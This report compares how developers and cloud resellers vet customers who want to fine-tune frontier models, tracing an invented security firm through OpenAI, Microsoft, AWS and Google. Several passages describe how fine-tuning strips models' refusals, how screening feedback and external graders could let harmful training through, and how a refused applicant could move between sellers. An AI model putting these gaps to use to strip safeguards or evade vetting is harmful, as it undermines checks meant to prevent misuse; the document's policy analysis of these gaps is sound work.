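# Customer Vetting for Frontier Model Fine-Tuning: Differences Between Developers and Cloud Resellers

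## How fine-tuning is sold and what customer checks cover

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further on a customer's data, which changes the model's behaviour. Businesses use it to teach a language model a house style, a scheme for sorting documents or the vocabulary of a trade. Some buy it from the model's developer, the company that built the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Others buy it from a cloud reseller, a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft that sells access to models, often ones built by another company. Each route to a model is a channel, and the developer's own platform is the direct channel.

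Customer vetting is the set of checks that a seller makes before granting access and repeats afterwards. Each seller runs its own checks, so a customer whom one seller refuses can apply to another, which may ask different or fewer questions. The same is true of ordinary access, where customers send requests to a model without retraining it. But fine-tuning customers can also change which requests the model will carry out.

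### What the customer gets

When a company pays to fine-tune a commercial model, the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, stay on the seller's machines. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, describes the usual process. The customer writes example prompts, pairs each with the answer it wants, and uploads them in a text file. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer then picks a base model and starts a job, which may take minutes or hours while OpenAI's system adjusts the weights. When the job finishes, the customer receives an identifier for the fine-tuned model and uses it in requests in place of a standard model's name.

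In reinforcement fine-tuning, as opposed to supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores each of the model's answers numerically. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the model to raise its score.

Cloud resellers work in much the same way. AWS bases the customer's tuned version on a private copy of the model and, according to its *Encryption of custom models*, stores and manages the result. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, customers have exclusive use of a model they tune on its hosted service and can delete it at any time, but they can't download it. Holding the weights makes vetting enforceable, because the seller can inspect a tuned model, monitor its use and switch it off. Once a developer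 has published weights for anyone to download, people can use the model without going through a seller.

### Why a seller would check

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests before release, but they don't rely on that training alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse, which includes restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted user groups and purposes so that fewer people can probe the remaining defences. This reasoning applies to every kind of access, but fine-tuning gives developers a further reason to vet customers because it can undo the model's refusals.

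*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how far harmful fine-tuning weakens refusals in five models that write code. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to open its answer with a refusal, using a list of 22 refusal phrases that they had reviewed by hand. The probability fell from between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model, to between 0.03 and 0.07 after harmful fine-tuning. A defence applied during training brought it back to between 0.34 and 0.77. In hosted fine-tuning the seller runs the training, so only the seller could apply this sort of defence. The measurements included the models' internal layers, which customers of a hosted service can't see, so they probably don't describe a commercial service with its own screening in place. A refusal in the opening words is also only an indirect measure of what the model goes on to write.

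*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) comes closer to the commercial case, since it includes GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. The researchers tuned the model on ordinary instruction datasets, including one called Dolly. After each pass through the data, they tested it five times with requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts that a safe model should decline, and scored the toxicity of the answers that were not refusals. Tuning could make these answers more toxic. The version trained on Dolly produced a death threat against a voter, and the researchers saw nothing similar from the original. The results show that a customer with no bad intent can end up with a less safe model, but they are little evidence of whether that model could produce a working cyberattack, which is very different from offensive text.

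*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 paper, notes that toxicity detectors can filter out openly harmful training examples but may pass harmless-looking ones that still weaken a model's safety. A seller that vets only customers' intentions will miss an honest customer whose data weakens the model's safety, and screening only the data may miss the same case, so the remaining check is to test the fine-tuned model.

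### Three ways to sell one model

Who can make these checks depends on how the sale is arranged. When a developer sells directly, it signs the contract, keeps the customer's identity records and runs the machines that produce the usage logs. It also knows which customers it has refused and why.

Anthropic also sells its Claude models through a cloud marketplace. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that customers access and pay for through an AWS account, while Anthropic operates the models. To sign up, customers accept agreements with both companies, then give Anthropic their organisation's name, entity type, country and intended use. Anthropic processes the prompts and answers, and AWS processes billing and identity metadata. Sign-up creates a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any the company already has, so Anthropic's vetting would have to match any refusal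 recorded against the old account to the new one. Anthropic holds both records and could do this.

In the remaining arrangement, the cloud provider runs the model itself, as AWS does through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure on which Claude runs there. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that its Bedrock team operates, and the developer can't see the logs, prompts or answers in them. Of the two companies, only AWS can therefore see what the customer does. The customer's main contract is with AWS, but the developer's licence also applies, and under AWS's *Request access to models* the customer accepts that licence by using the model for the first time. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* adds that Anthropic is not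 responsible for the cloud platforms and that customers must also follow the cloud provider's policies.

Anthropic keeps some influence over Claude customers who use AWS. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access to their models, and that AWS staff do the reviewing. This condition applies to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic also decides which Claude customers may have zero data retention, an exemption from the storage of their prompts and answers. AWS may also share some customer information with Anthropic. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), produced by an automated tracker of contract terms, reports that AWS amended its terms in June 2026 so that it could notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Claude, though a tracker's summary is weaker evidence than the clause itself. Similarly, Microsoft may give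 the publisher of a hosted model in its catalog a customer's contact details and usage volume, but it doesn't share prompts.

| Arrangement | Contract | Identity records | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells directly | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic for the service, AWS for the account and billing | AWS for the account, Anthropic for the organisation form | Anthropic for prompts and answers, AWS for billing metadata |
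| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS, with Anthropic's licence on top | AWS | AWS, for models whose traffic it retains |

Both Claude rows describe ordinary access. The split between developer and reseller is wider for fine-tuning on Bedrock, because AWS doesn't share the customer's training data with third parties. The original model's developer sees neither the training examples nor the later conversations with the fine-tuned model.

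### Five checks and one applicant

Channels can be compared on five checks: verification of the customer's identity, verification of its ownership and location, use-case review, screening of the training data and the tuned model, and abuse monitoring. The first three come close to what banks call "know your customer" (KYC), which means verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do.

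An invented applicant shows how they differ. Kestrel Lane Security has twelve employees, who break into clients' networks with permission and report the weaknesses they find. The firm wants to fine-tune a model on 400 of its old reports so that the model drafts new ones in the right format. The old reports contain working attack code, and some quote messages from extortionists who threatened a client's staff.

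Kestrel Lane can easily pass an identity check because it is a real firm with a website, and its director has a company card. The form for Claude Platform on AWS collects a name and a type of entity, and AWS requires a valid payment method before a customer can use a third-party model on Bedrock. Neither Anthropic's nor AWS's documentation mentions checking the answers against a company register, so a customer who lied carefully might get as far as Kestrel Lane does.

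Suppose a foreign investment fund owns a third of the firm. An ownership check covers who owns the applicant, and a location check covers where the applicant and its owners are. The form for Claude Platform on AWS has a field for country but none for owners, so the fund would go unnoticed unless somebody looked further.

A security firm is most likely to run into difficulty when its stated use case is reviewed, because an honest description of its work resembles a description of crime. AWS concedes on its public-sector blog that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from legitimate business need. A human reviewer might be able to, but AWS grants new customers access to Claude on Bedrock as soon as they successfully submit a form required by Anthropic, which suggests that the decision is automated. The form asks for the customer's company, website, industry, intended users and use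 cases. In July 2026 AWS also waived it for customers who reached Claude through Bedrock's newer "bedrock-mantle" connection. Customers can still be refused at this stage. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a post on AWS's support forum, a customer reports that submitting the form produced an unexplained authorisation error and an instruction to open a support case, though the customer's post is the only account of this. Anthropic has a separate form, *Cyber Use Case*, for security workers whose legitimate requests are blocked by its safeguards. All of this concerns ordinary access to Claude rather than fine-tuning.

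Screening of training data and tuned models exists only for fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes two rounds of screening. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the tuned model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of harm. OpenAI tests the tuned model against a list of categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail.

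The attack code in Kestrel Lane's data fits none of Microsoft's four categories, but the extortionists' threats quoted in its reports fit "violence" well. The quotations could therefore get the application rejected while the exploits passed. A real customer had a similar problem. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Ayala (2025) wrote that her organisation had Microsoft's permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but its training job had still failed because the data contained violence. The flagged lines were essential to the classifier she was building. Screening results can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset for planning data analysis passed OpenAI's tests and later failed them with the same settings. A reply in the thread attributed this to a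 fault that OpenAI had since fixed. Microsoft keeps only a verdict of "deployable" or "not deployable" from its own checks, so another seller would learn very little from it.

If the firm is approved, the seller still does abuse monitoring, which is automated or human review of use after access begins. A model that writes about break-ins all day will probably be flagged. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email the account holder about suspicious activity and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so a small firm could lose its model if the email goes to an old billing address that nobody checks. In the June 2026 version of that policy, AWS stated that its classifiers might also run on models fine-tuned in Bedrock, and that it might share classifier metrics, but not prompts or answers, with the developers.

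At each of these points, two sellers can reach different decisions about Kestrel Lane. If sellers decide separately, the most permissive one sets the effective standard, because an applicant needs only one approval. A developer might study the firm's ownership for a month and refuse it, but the refusal would achieve nothing if a reseller of the same model never asked about owners. Even when sellers are equally strict, each further application is another chance to be approved by mistake. A second seller can also correct an error, as it would if the first had turned away Kestrel Lane, an honest firm, over a few quoted threats. A second approval does harm when the lenient seller knows less about the customer than the strict one did.

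The problem has narrowed for fine-tuning because few frontier models can now be fine-tuned through more than one channel. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service, and Microsoft advertised that it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from April 2026.

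## OpenAI's models at OpenAI and at Microsoft

OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on its own platform in May 2026, but new customers can still fine-tune its models through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that sells access to AI models. OpenAI verified who its customers were, though only for some fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft asks most fine-tuning customers for little more than an Azure account, and relies on screening their data and the finished model.

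### How OpenAI verifies an organisation

OpenAI may require customers to pass "organization verification" before using certain models and features. As of November 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the process has an identity part and a business part, and customers must complete one or both, depending on the product.

To verify identity, someone at the organisation photographs an original government-issued ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and takes a selfie if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries it supports, and it rejects scans, photocopies and digital ID cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify several. This makes it harder for a refused customer to return under a new company name. A colleague could presumably try again with their own passport, and OpenAI doesn't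 say whether it would connect the two attempts.

For the business part, the organisation gives its legal name and address and describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and for proof that the person filling in the form is authorised to do so. It may then compare the answers with official business or tax records and carry out what it calls "compliance or risk screening". OpenAI doesn't explain what this screening covers. It mentions neither sanctions lists nor the identity of the owners, so whether it checks ownership is unknown.

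OpenAI can approve the application, refuse it or ask for more information. Applications commonly fail for reasons such as a blurry photograph, a technical fault or an organisation not meeting the eligibility requirements. OpenAI won't give further details of a particular decision, and its staff can't manually override the result, though some applicants can retry or appeal. A refused organisation keeps its existing access. Even after approval, some products require a further review, as OpenAI's cyber access programme might for a security firm.

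OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning in its description of verification, but in its 2025 announcement *Fine-tuning updates* it opened reinforcement fine-tuning to "verified organizations". The service covered o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In the same announcement, OpenAI added supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, its cheapest model at the time, without requiring verification. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that customers on every paid tier could fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano.

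Customers' replies to the announcement mostly fit this reading. One didn't want to hand over a government ID, regretted missing the features that required it, and thanked OpenAI for making GPT-4.1 nano available for fine-tuning. Another couldn't access GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuning and didn't know why. It is less clear whether OpenAI ever required verification for supervised fine-tuning of its larger models, such as GPT-4.1.

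This distinction was strange if the concern was misuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer writes the answers that the model learns to give, and researchers made GPT-4o-mini's answers more toxic by training it on ordinary examples of this kind. OpenAI may have been more cautious about o4-mini because it was more capable, but the company didn't explain the difference.

The check also seems to have been light. Greenblatt's *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, written about a month after the launch, describes verifying an organisation for reinforcement fine-tuning. Somebody on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, and OpenAI accepted the application immediately. Greenblatt doesn't mention business records or a statement of purpose. He thought OpenAI might also require a certain level of past spending, but a customer could reach the highest level by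 spending $1,000.

This is one person's experience, and OpenAI may have treated other applicants differently. It suggests that in 2025 OpenAI was verifying a person more than an organisation. It isn't clear when OpenAI began asking for business records. If it began after 7 May 2026, no new fine-tuning customer ever went through that check.

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On 2 July it extended the bar to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

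Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for most customers will be soon. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned one of them just before the training deadline could use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity, as it sometimes does.

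OpenAI has probably already ended reinforcement fine-tuning, which it supported only on o4-mini. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer pointed out that o4-mini was due to shut down later in 2026. By November, the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its published timeline. In another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quotes lines from the company's email that give dates but no explanation. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and a participant in the other thread blamed a shortage of computing power. Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing code written by AI agents, linked the decision to fine-tuning being less necessary for newer models. None of these outside explanations involves safety.

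Before 7 May 2026, an organisation that couldn't get reinforcement fine-tuning from OpenAI might have failed a check. Since the closure on that date, OpenAI has rejected every new customer, however respectable. Most organisations that now go to Microsoft because OpenAI wouldn't fine-tune a model for them were probably turned away only because they applied too late.

### What Microsoft asks of a fine-tuning customer

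As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists an Azure subscription, a Foundry project and a suitable role in that project as the requirements. A "Foundry User" may train a model, but only a "Foundry Owner" may deploy it (put it into service). These roles control what a customer's own staff can do and give Microsoft no information about the customer. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) began letting customers open a pay-as-you-go subscription inside Foundry, without going through the main Azure website.

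Under the June 2026 version of Microsoft's Limited Access rules, all Azure customers are eligible for the models that Azure sells, unless the service indicates otherwise. They may use the models in any way that complies with Microsoft's terms and code of conduct. Customers need to register only if they want to use a model that Microsoft has designated as Limited Access or modify certain safeguards. Microsoft decides who is eligible for Limited Access models but doesn't name those models in the rules. The rules apply to model access in general and don't address fine-tuning separately.

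Microsoft's 2024 rules, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, allowed only approved enterprise customers and partners to use OpenAI's models on Azure. They had to register, declare every intended use and submit another form before adding a new one. Microsoft has since dropped this use-case review for ordinary customers. A security firm can now start work without telling Microsoft what it does, and its purpose matters only if the firm breaks the code of conduct or applies for something restricted.

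What a fine-tuning customer has to go through depends most on which model they choose. The Microsoft column below combines the company's May 2026 list with its announcements from earlier and later that year, so individual models may have changed status since.

| Model | At OpenAI | At Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | No new customers; models shut down on 14 January 2027 | Customers who were fine-tuning them by 31 March 2026 |
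| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Azure subscribers; no separate application mentioned |
| o4-mini (reinforcement fine-tuning) | Verified organisations; probably ended | Azure subscribers; no separate application mentioned |
| GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning) | Not offered | Approval required |

Microsoft selects fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o by the date they became customers. In February, the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could continue training both models after the normal cut-off. Anyone else had until 31 March to become a fine-tuning customer. Microsoft used the post to invite newcomers to bring over their training data and reuse the code they had written for OpenAI. The post mentions no check on who they were or why they wanted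 the models.

The post says training will end no earlier than "2026-09-31", a date that doesn't exist, so customers can count on training only until about the end of September 2026. Models they have already fine-tuned can stay in service until 31 March 2027, two and a half months after OpenAI shuts down the same base models on its own platform.

Microsoft was also expanding its sales of o4-mini while OpenAI prepared to leave the market. In April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI began turning away newcomers, Microsoft (2026) let customers start reinforcement fine-tuning jobs for o4-mini from 13 Azure regions at lower prices. OpenAI had required verification for the same model, but Microsoft didn't announce an equivalent condition.

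### The gate on GPT-5

GPT-5 is the exception to this easy access. At the end of May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to "gated GA". GA, or general availability, is the stage at which Microsoft offers a service for production use with a guaranteed level of support. "Gated" means that customers must request access through Foundry's model catalog and wait for approval.

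Microsoft doesn't say who decides which applicants can fine-tune GPT-5, or by what criteria. Its rules let it set the criteria for Limited Access services, which may include GPT-5 fine-tuning, although Microsoft doesn't describe it as one in the announcement. The reviewers might examine an applicant's owners and purpose closely, or they might only ration computing capacity among large customers.

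OpenAI's role is just as unclear. Under its private agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI could have a veto over applicants, a right to be told about them, or no involvement at all. There is also no OpenAI decision on the same service to compare with Microsoft's, because Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, while OpenAI limited its own to o4-mini.

Without a further check by Microsoft, an approved customer could also pass a tuned GPT-5 to an organisation that never applied for approval. Foundry saves versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and Microsoft lets customers copy them from one Azure subscription to another. Microsoft doesn't mention an approval check on the receiving subscription in its fine-tuning guide. It may well block such copies for restricted models, but it would need to do so when the customer copies the checkpoint, since the original approval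 covers only that customer.

### Who may turn off the safeguards

Microsoft is stricter about customers who want to remove its safeguards than about customers who want to fine-tune. Foundry runs content filters, which Microsoft calls guardrails, on the models it sells. Microsoft lets any customer adjust the severity level at which the filters act, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to change abuse monitoring, including any human review.

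Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or those in an eligible programme, may apply for either exemption. Microsoft sets further requirements that its rules don't specify, and warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for switching off abuse monitoring. An account team presumably knows more about its customer than Microsoft could learn from a sign-up page. But companies assign account teams for commercial reasons, so the rule favours large buyers and may exclude a small firm with a good reason to apply.

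These exemptions apply to using a model, not to training it. Microsoft sets its own thresholds for screening training data and tuned models, and customers can't change them, which would explain why Ayala's training job failed despite her filter approval. A customer with an exemption can therefore run a model with the filters off, but any fine-tuned version must first pass the same screening as everyone else's.

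### Screening the data and the model

Microsoft's 2025 guide to its two rounds of screening covers only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft appears to do some testing on newer models too, because it runs safety evaluations before a customer can deploy a checkpoint from a paused job on any OpenAI model.

OpenAI automatically screened the training and test data for reinforcement fine-tuning when a job began. The smallest job Greenblatt ran, with 14 training examples and six validation examples, took two hours. He estimated that it would have taken about 20 minutes without the start-up and finishing stages, which included data validation and a final check against OpenAI's usage policies.

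OpenAI tests for "illicit" content, which is not one of Microsoft's four categories. OpenAI defines it as advice or instruction on committing illicit acts and gives "how to shoplift" as an example. A model that had learned to write working attack code might fail this test at OpenAI and pass all four of Microsoft's, although neither company mentions attack code. Both test for violence, so quoted threats could cause problems at either.

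Neither company's guidance indicates that a failed test marks the customer as suspect. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. Microsoft invites the customer to correct the data and try again, while OpenAI suggests using the results to decide what to retrain. Honest customers need this information to find the offending examples, but a dishonest customer could use it to learn how much harmful material will get through. Microsoft doesn't charge for training runs that end in failure, so the failed attempts there would be free.

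Reinforcement fine-tuning complicates the screening because the training file may contain only prompts. The grader determines which answers the model learns to prefer, so a file of innocent prompts could still train a model badly if the grader rewarded harmful answers. In 2025 OpenAI didn't allow graders that ran outside its own systems, but Microsoft lists "endpoint-based" graders among the kinds it supports. An endpoint is an address where a program receives requests from other programs, so the scoring can presumably run on the customer's own server. Microsoft would then see the scores but not the rules that produced them. That would make the test of the finished model more important, but as Microsoft describes it, the test covers only four kinds of harm.

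### A refused organisation applies to Foundry

Suppose that in April 2026 Kestrel Lane, the invented security firm, wanted to use reinforcement fine-tuning to make o4-mini better at ranking security weaknesses. Its director submitted her passport and the company's records to OpenAI, which declined to verify the firm. In June she applied to Microsoft.

OpenAI's refusal would have restricted Kestrel Lane less than it might seem. The firm kept its existing access, and before 7 May it could probably have used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano without verification. If it had run such a job before OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers, it would have counted as an existing customer. It could then have kept creating jobs until 6 January 2027, provided it was still using the fine-tuned model that summer. OpenAI doesn't say that it withdraws fine-tuning from a customer who fails verification.

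On Foundry, the director opens a subscription and creates a project. Microsoft's Limited Access rules make the firm eligible by default and don't require it to disclose a refusal by another seller. OpenAI doesn't say that it tells Microsoft about failed verifications. Microsoft may run checks when it opens an Azure account, but its fine-tuning guide and access rules don't describe any. Microsoft could also have heard about Kestrel Lane through a private arrangement with OpenAI.

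Even if Microsoft heard of the refusal, the news might not help. OpenAI declines applicants for blurry photographs as well as for failing to meet its eligibility requirements, and Microsoft couldn't tell which reason applied from the word "declined" alone. If the problem was the photograph, Microsoft would do no harm by accepting the firm. If OpenAI's risk screening had found something about the foreign fund that owns a third of the firm, Microsoft would need to find that out for itself, and nothing in its published requirements for o4-mini would prompt it to look.

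The director then picks o4-mini from the list, the same model OpenAI had refused to fine-tune for her. Microsoft's guide mentions no application for it. She uploads her prompts, which Microsoft's data screening might reject because some quote the extortionists' threats. If they are rejected, she can remove the quotations and resubmit. Microsoft then trains the model and tests it before she can deploy it.

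The guardrails and abuse monitoring stay on once the model is running. Kestrel Lane is unlikely to have a Microsoft account team, so it probably can't apply to remove them unless it belongs to an eligible programme. This limits what an organisation that OpenAI had refused could do with its tuned model, but the same limit applies to organisations OpenAI had approved.

Under the two companies' published rules, then, Kestrel Lane could probably buy from Microsoft the job that OpenAI had denied it. This is an inference from the rules and isn't evidence that a real customer has done so. Unpublished checks at Microsoft could stop the firm at any point, most plausibly when it opened the account.

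If the director asked for GPT-5 instead, somebody would have to approve her request. Microsoft might ask about the firm's owners and its purpose, or ask OpenAI whether it knew of any objection. Responsibility for a bad decision would depend on the contracts among the companies and the customer.

### OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock

Kestrel Lane might also try Amazon Bedrock, which has sold access to OpenAI's closed models (those whose weights OpenAI hasn't published) since at least July 2026. Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 family became generally available there that month. This access lets customers send requests to the models but not alter them.

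The fine-tuning AWS has announced for OpenAI's models is for open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In February, AWS extended reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock to OpenAI's GPT-OSS family (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Its documentation for the new OpenAI-compatible interface lists gpt-oss-20b as a supported model. It is unconfirmed whether customers can fine-tune GPT-5.6 or any other closed OpenAI model on Bedrock. Bedrock's catalogue includes closed models, but that doesn't show that customers can fine-tune them.

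Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b, as a public preview. A refusal by any seller would achieve little, however, because Kestrel Lane could download the weights and train the model on rented hardware without OpenAI or Microsoft screening its data.

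## Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Gemini on Google Cloud

A customer whom OpenAI turned away could ask Microsoft to fine-tune the same model. Customers who want to fine-tune Claude or Gemini have less choice. AWS was the only company to offer fine-tuning of Claude as a managed service, and it stopped accepting new jobs in March 2026. Google Cloud is now the only place to fine-tune Gemini. When only one company offers fine-tuning for a model, customers can't turn to another seller with lighter checks, but that company's own checks may still be light.

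### How AWS opened and closed Claude fine-tuning

AWS first offered Claude fine-tuning as a service in which its own specialists did much of the work. From early 2024, customers could join a programme at the AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, whose scientists and engineers help companies build AI products. AWS offered to help each customer define its requirements, decide how to evaluate the model and work with its training data. Anthropic's science team would collaborate on the tuning, and the customer would then use its private version of Claude through Bedrock. Interested companies had to contact their AWS account team.

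AWS staff on the programme had to understand what the customer wanted and handle the data, so a customer with a harmful purpose would have had to hide it from the people training the model. AWS didn't present the programme as a form of vetting, though. Anthropic's scientists may also have learned something about the customer, but AWS didn't explain whether they saw the data or could turn a project down.

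In July 2024, AWS opened a preview in which customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 model, themselves. Anthropic's announcement on its own website, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, said customers would train and test their models through Bedrock's console or API. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) explains that customers first had to ask AWS to consider them, through an account team or a support ticket. AWS gave no criteria for choosing among them. It may have been checking their purposes or only rationing a new service.

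AWS dropped this request when it made the service generally available on 1 November 2024, a release it announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Training took place only in AWS's Oregon region. A demonstration in AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* shows no application step between choosing the model and starting the training job. Customers have to buy reserved computing capacity before they can use the fine-tuned model.

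AWS's requirements for the training file were technical. The file had to contain between 32 and 10,000 lines, each with fewer than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and AWS advised customers to avoid certain words that mark a change of speaker. AWS described no scan for harmful examples and no safety test of the finished model. Kestrel Lane's 400 old reports, including the attack code in them, would have met the file requirements if none was too long. AWS may have run checks that it didn't mention, but a customer following the demonstration would not have seen any.

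The service accepted new jobs for 16 months. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku entered "legacy" status in Oregon on 10 March 2026, and customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on a legacy model. Customers who had already tuned it could keep using their versions until the model reached the end of its life there on 10 September. After that date, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with Anthropic, the model's provider.

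No newer Claude model appears to have replaced Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning on Bedrock. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed it as the only Anthropic model, although AWS had stopped accepting new jobs for it four months earlier. AWS could have added another since then, or could be tuning newer models privately for large customers. On the published evidence, though, a new customer in December 2026 can't fine-tune any Claude model on Bedrock. Customers can still use newer Claude models without fine-tuning.

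### The form for first-time Claude customers

Customers need access to a base model before they can fine-tune it, according to AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*. Customers fine-tuning Claude therefore first had to complete Anthropic's first-time-use form, the same one that customers submit for ordinary access. AWS enabled most Bedrock models by default in October 2025 but kept the form for Anthropic's models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

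Customers give short answers about the company and its intended users, and can describe their use cases in up to 8,192 characters. Individual developers and students without a company website can give AWS a personal portfolio or GitHub profile instead. The form has no field for an identity document, a registration number or the company's owners, although Anthropic restricts who may own its customers. It also has no question about fine-tuning, so a customer would reveal a plan to retrain the model only by mentioning it in the description.

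AWS doesn't disclose who reads the answers, but customers get access immediately after submitting them, so it is very unlikely that a person reads them first. AWS's *PutUseCaseForModelAccess*, the technical reference for submitting the form from a program, lists errors for missing permissions, invalid input, excessive requests and server faults, but none for an unacceptable use case. Classmethod's *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください* (2025), a guide in Japanese from a company that resells Claude, shows an employee completing the form and receiving no confirmation. The guide describes this as sending a use case to Anthropic. AWS or Anthropic could still review the answers later or use them when investigating a customer for abuse.

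AWS appears to check some customers more closely. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a customer reports having a valid payment card and no overdue bills but still getting an error message with instructions to open a support case with "details about your use case". Someone at AWS presumably reads those details. In AWS GovCloud, a separate set of regions for US government work, AWS tells applicants that it grants or denies access based on their answers, but it doesn't publish the criteria there either.

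Companies often divide their work among several AWS accounts and group these into an "organization" under one management account. If the management account submits the form, the other accounts inherit the access. AWS calls this an "approval" in *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* and presents it as a way to avoid repeated paperwork. A customer has to submit the form again only for certain regions switched off by default.

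This suits a company whose departments do similar work. But if a large accountancy group bought Kestrel Lane and moved Kestrel Lane's AWS account into the group's organization, Kestrel Lane would inherit access that the group had obtained by describing tax software. Nobody would have to tell AWS or Anthropic about the attack code. When AWS still offered fine-tuning, the inherited access would also have met the stated requirement for tuning Claude 3 Haiku.

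### What Google asks of a Gemini fine-tuning customer

Google Cloud sells Gemini through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Most of the models customers can fine-tune there are from the "Flash" line, which Google builds for speed and low cost. The dates below for Gemini 3 and 4 come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and those for older models come from a December 2025 Google Cloud guide.

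| Model | Supervised fine-tuning on Google Cloud |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General release on 20 November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | General release on 19 October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite | Offered in December 2025; status a year later unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Offered in December 2025; probably ended |
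| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | None announced by 23 November 2026 |

The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is based on a forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, in which a customer cites a Google notice that the model would shut down on 17 October 2026 and asks whether tuned versions would stop working too. If the shutdown went ahead, Google no longer offers tuning for any of its larger "Pro" models, as far as its recent announcements show. Google has released four Gemini 4 models for ordinary use since October without announcing tuning for them.

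A customer needs little more than a working cloud account to fine-tune Gemini on Google Cloud. gemini-ex's *Model Fine-Tuning Guide*, written for an unofficial software library, lists the requirements as a Google Cloud project with billing enabled, online storage for the training file and suitable permissions. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives the steps for starting a job but doesn't mention customers having to prove their identity or explain their purpose.

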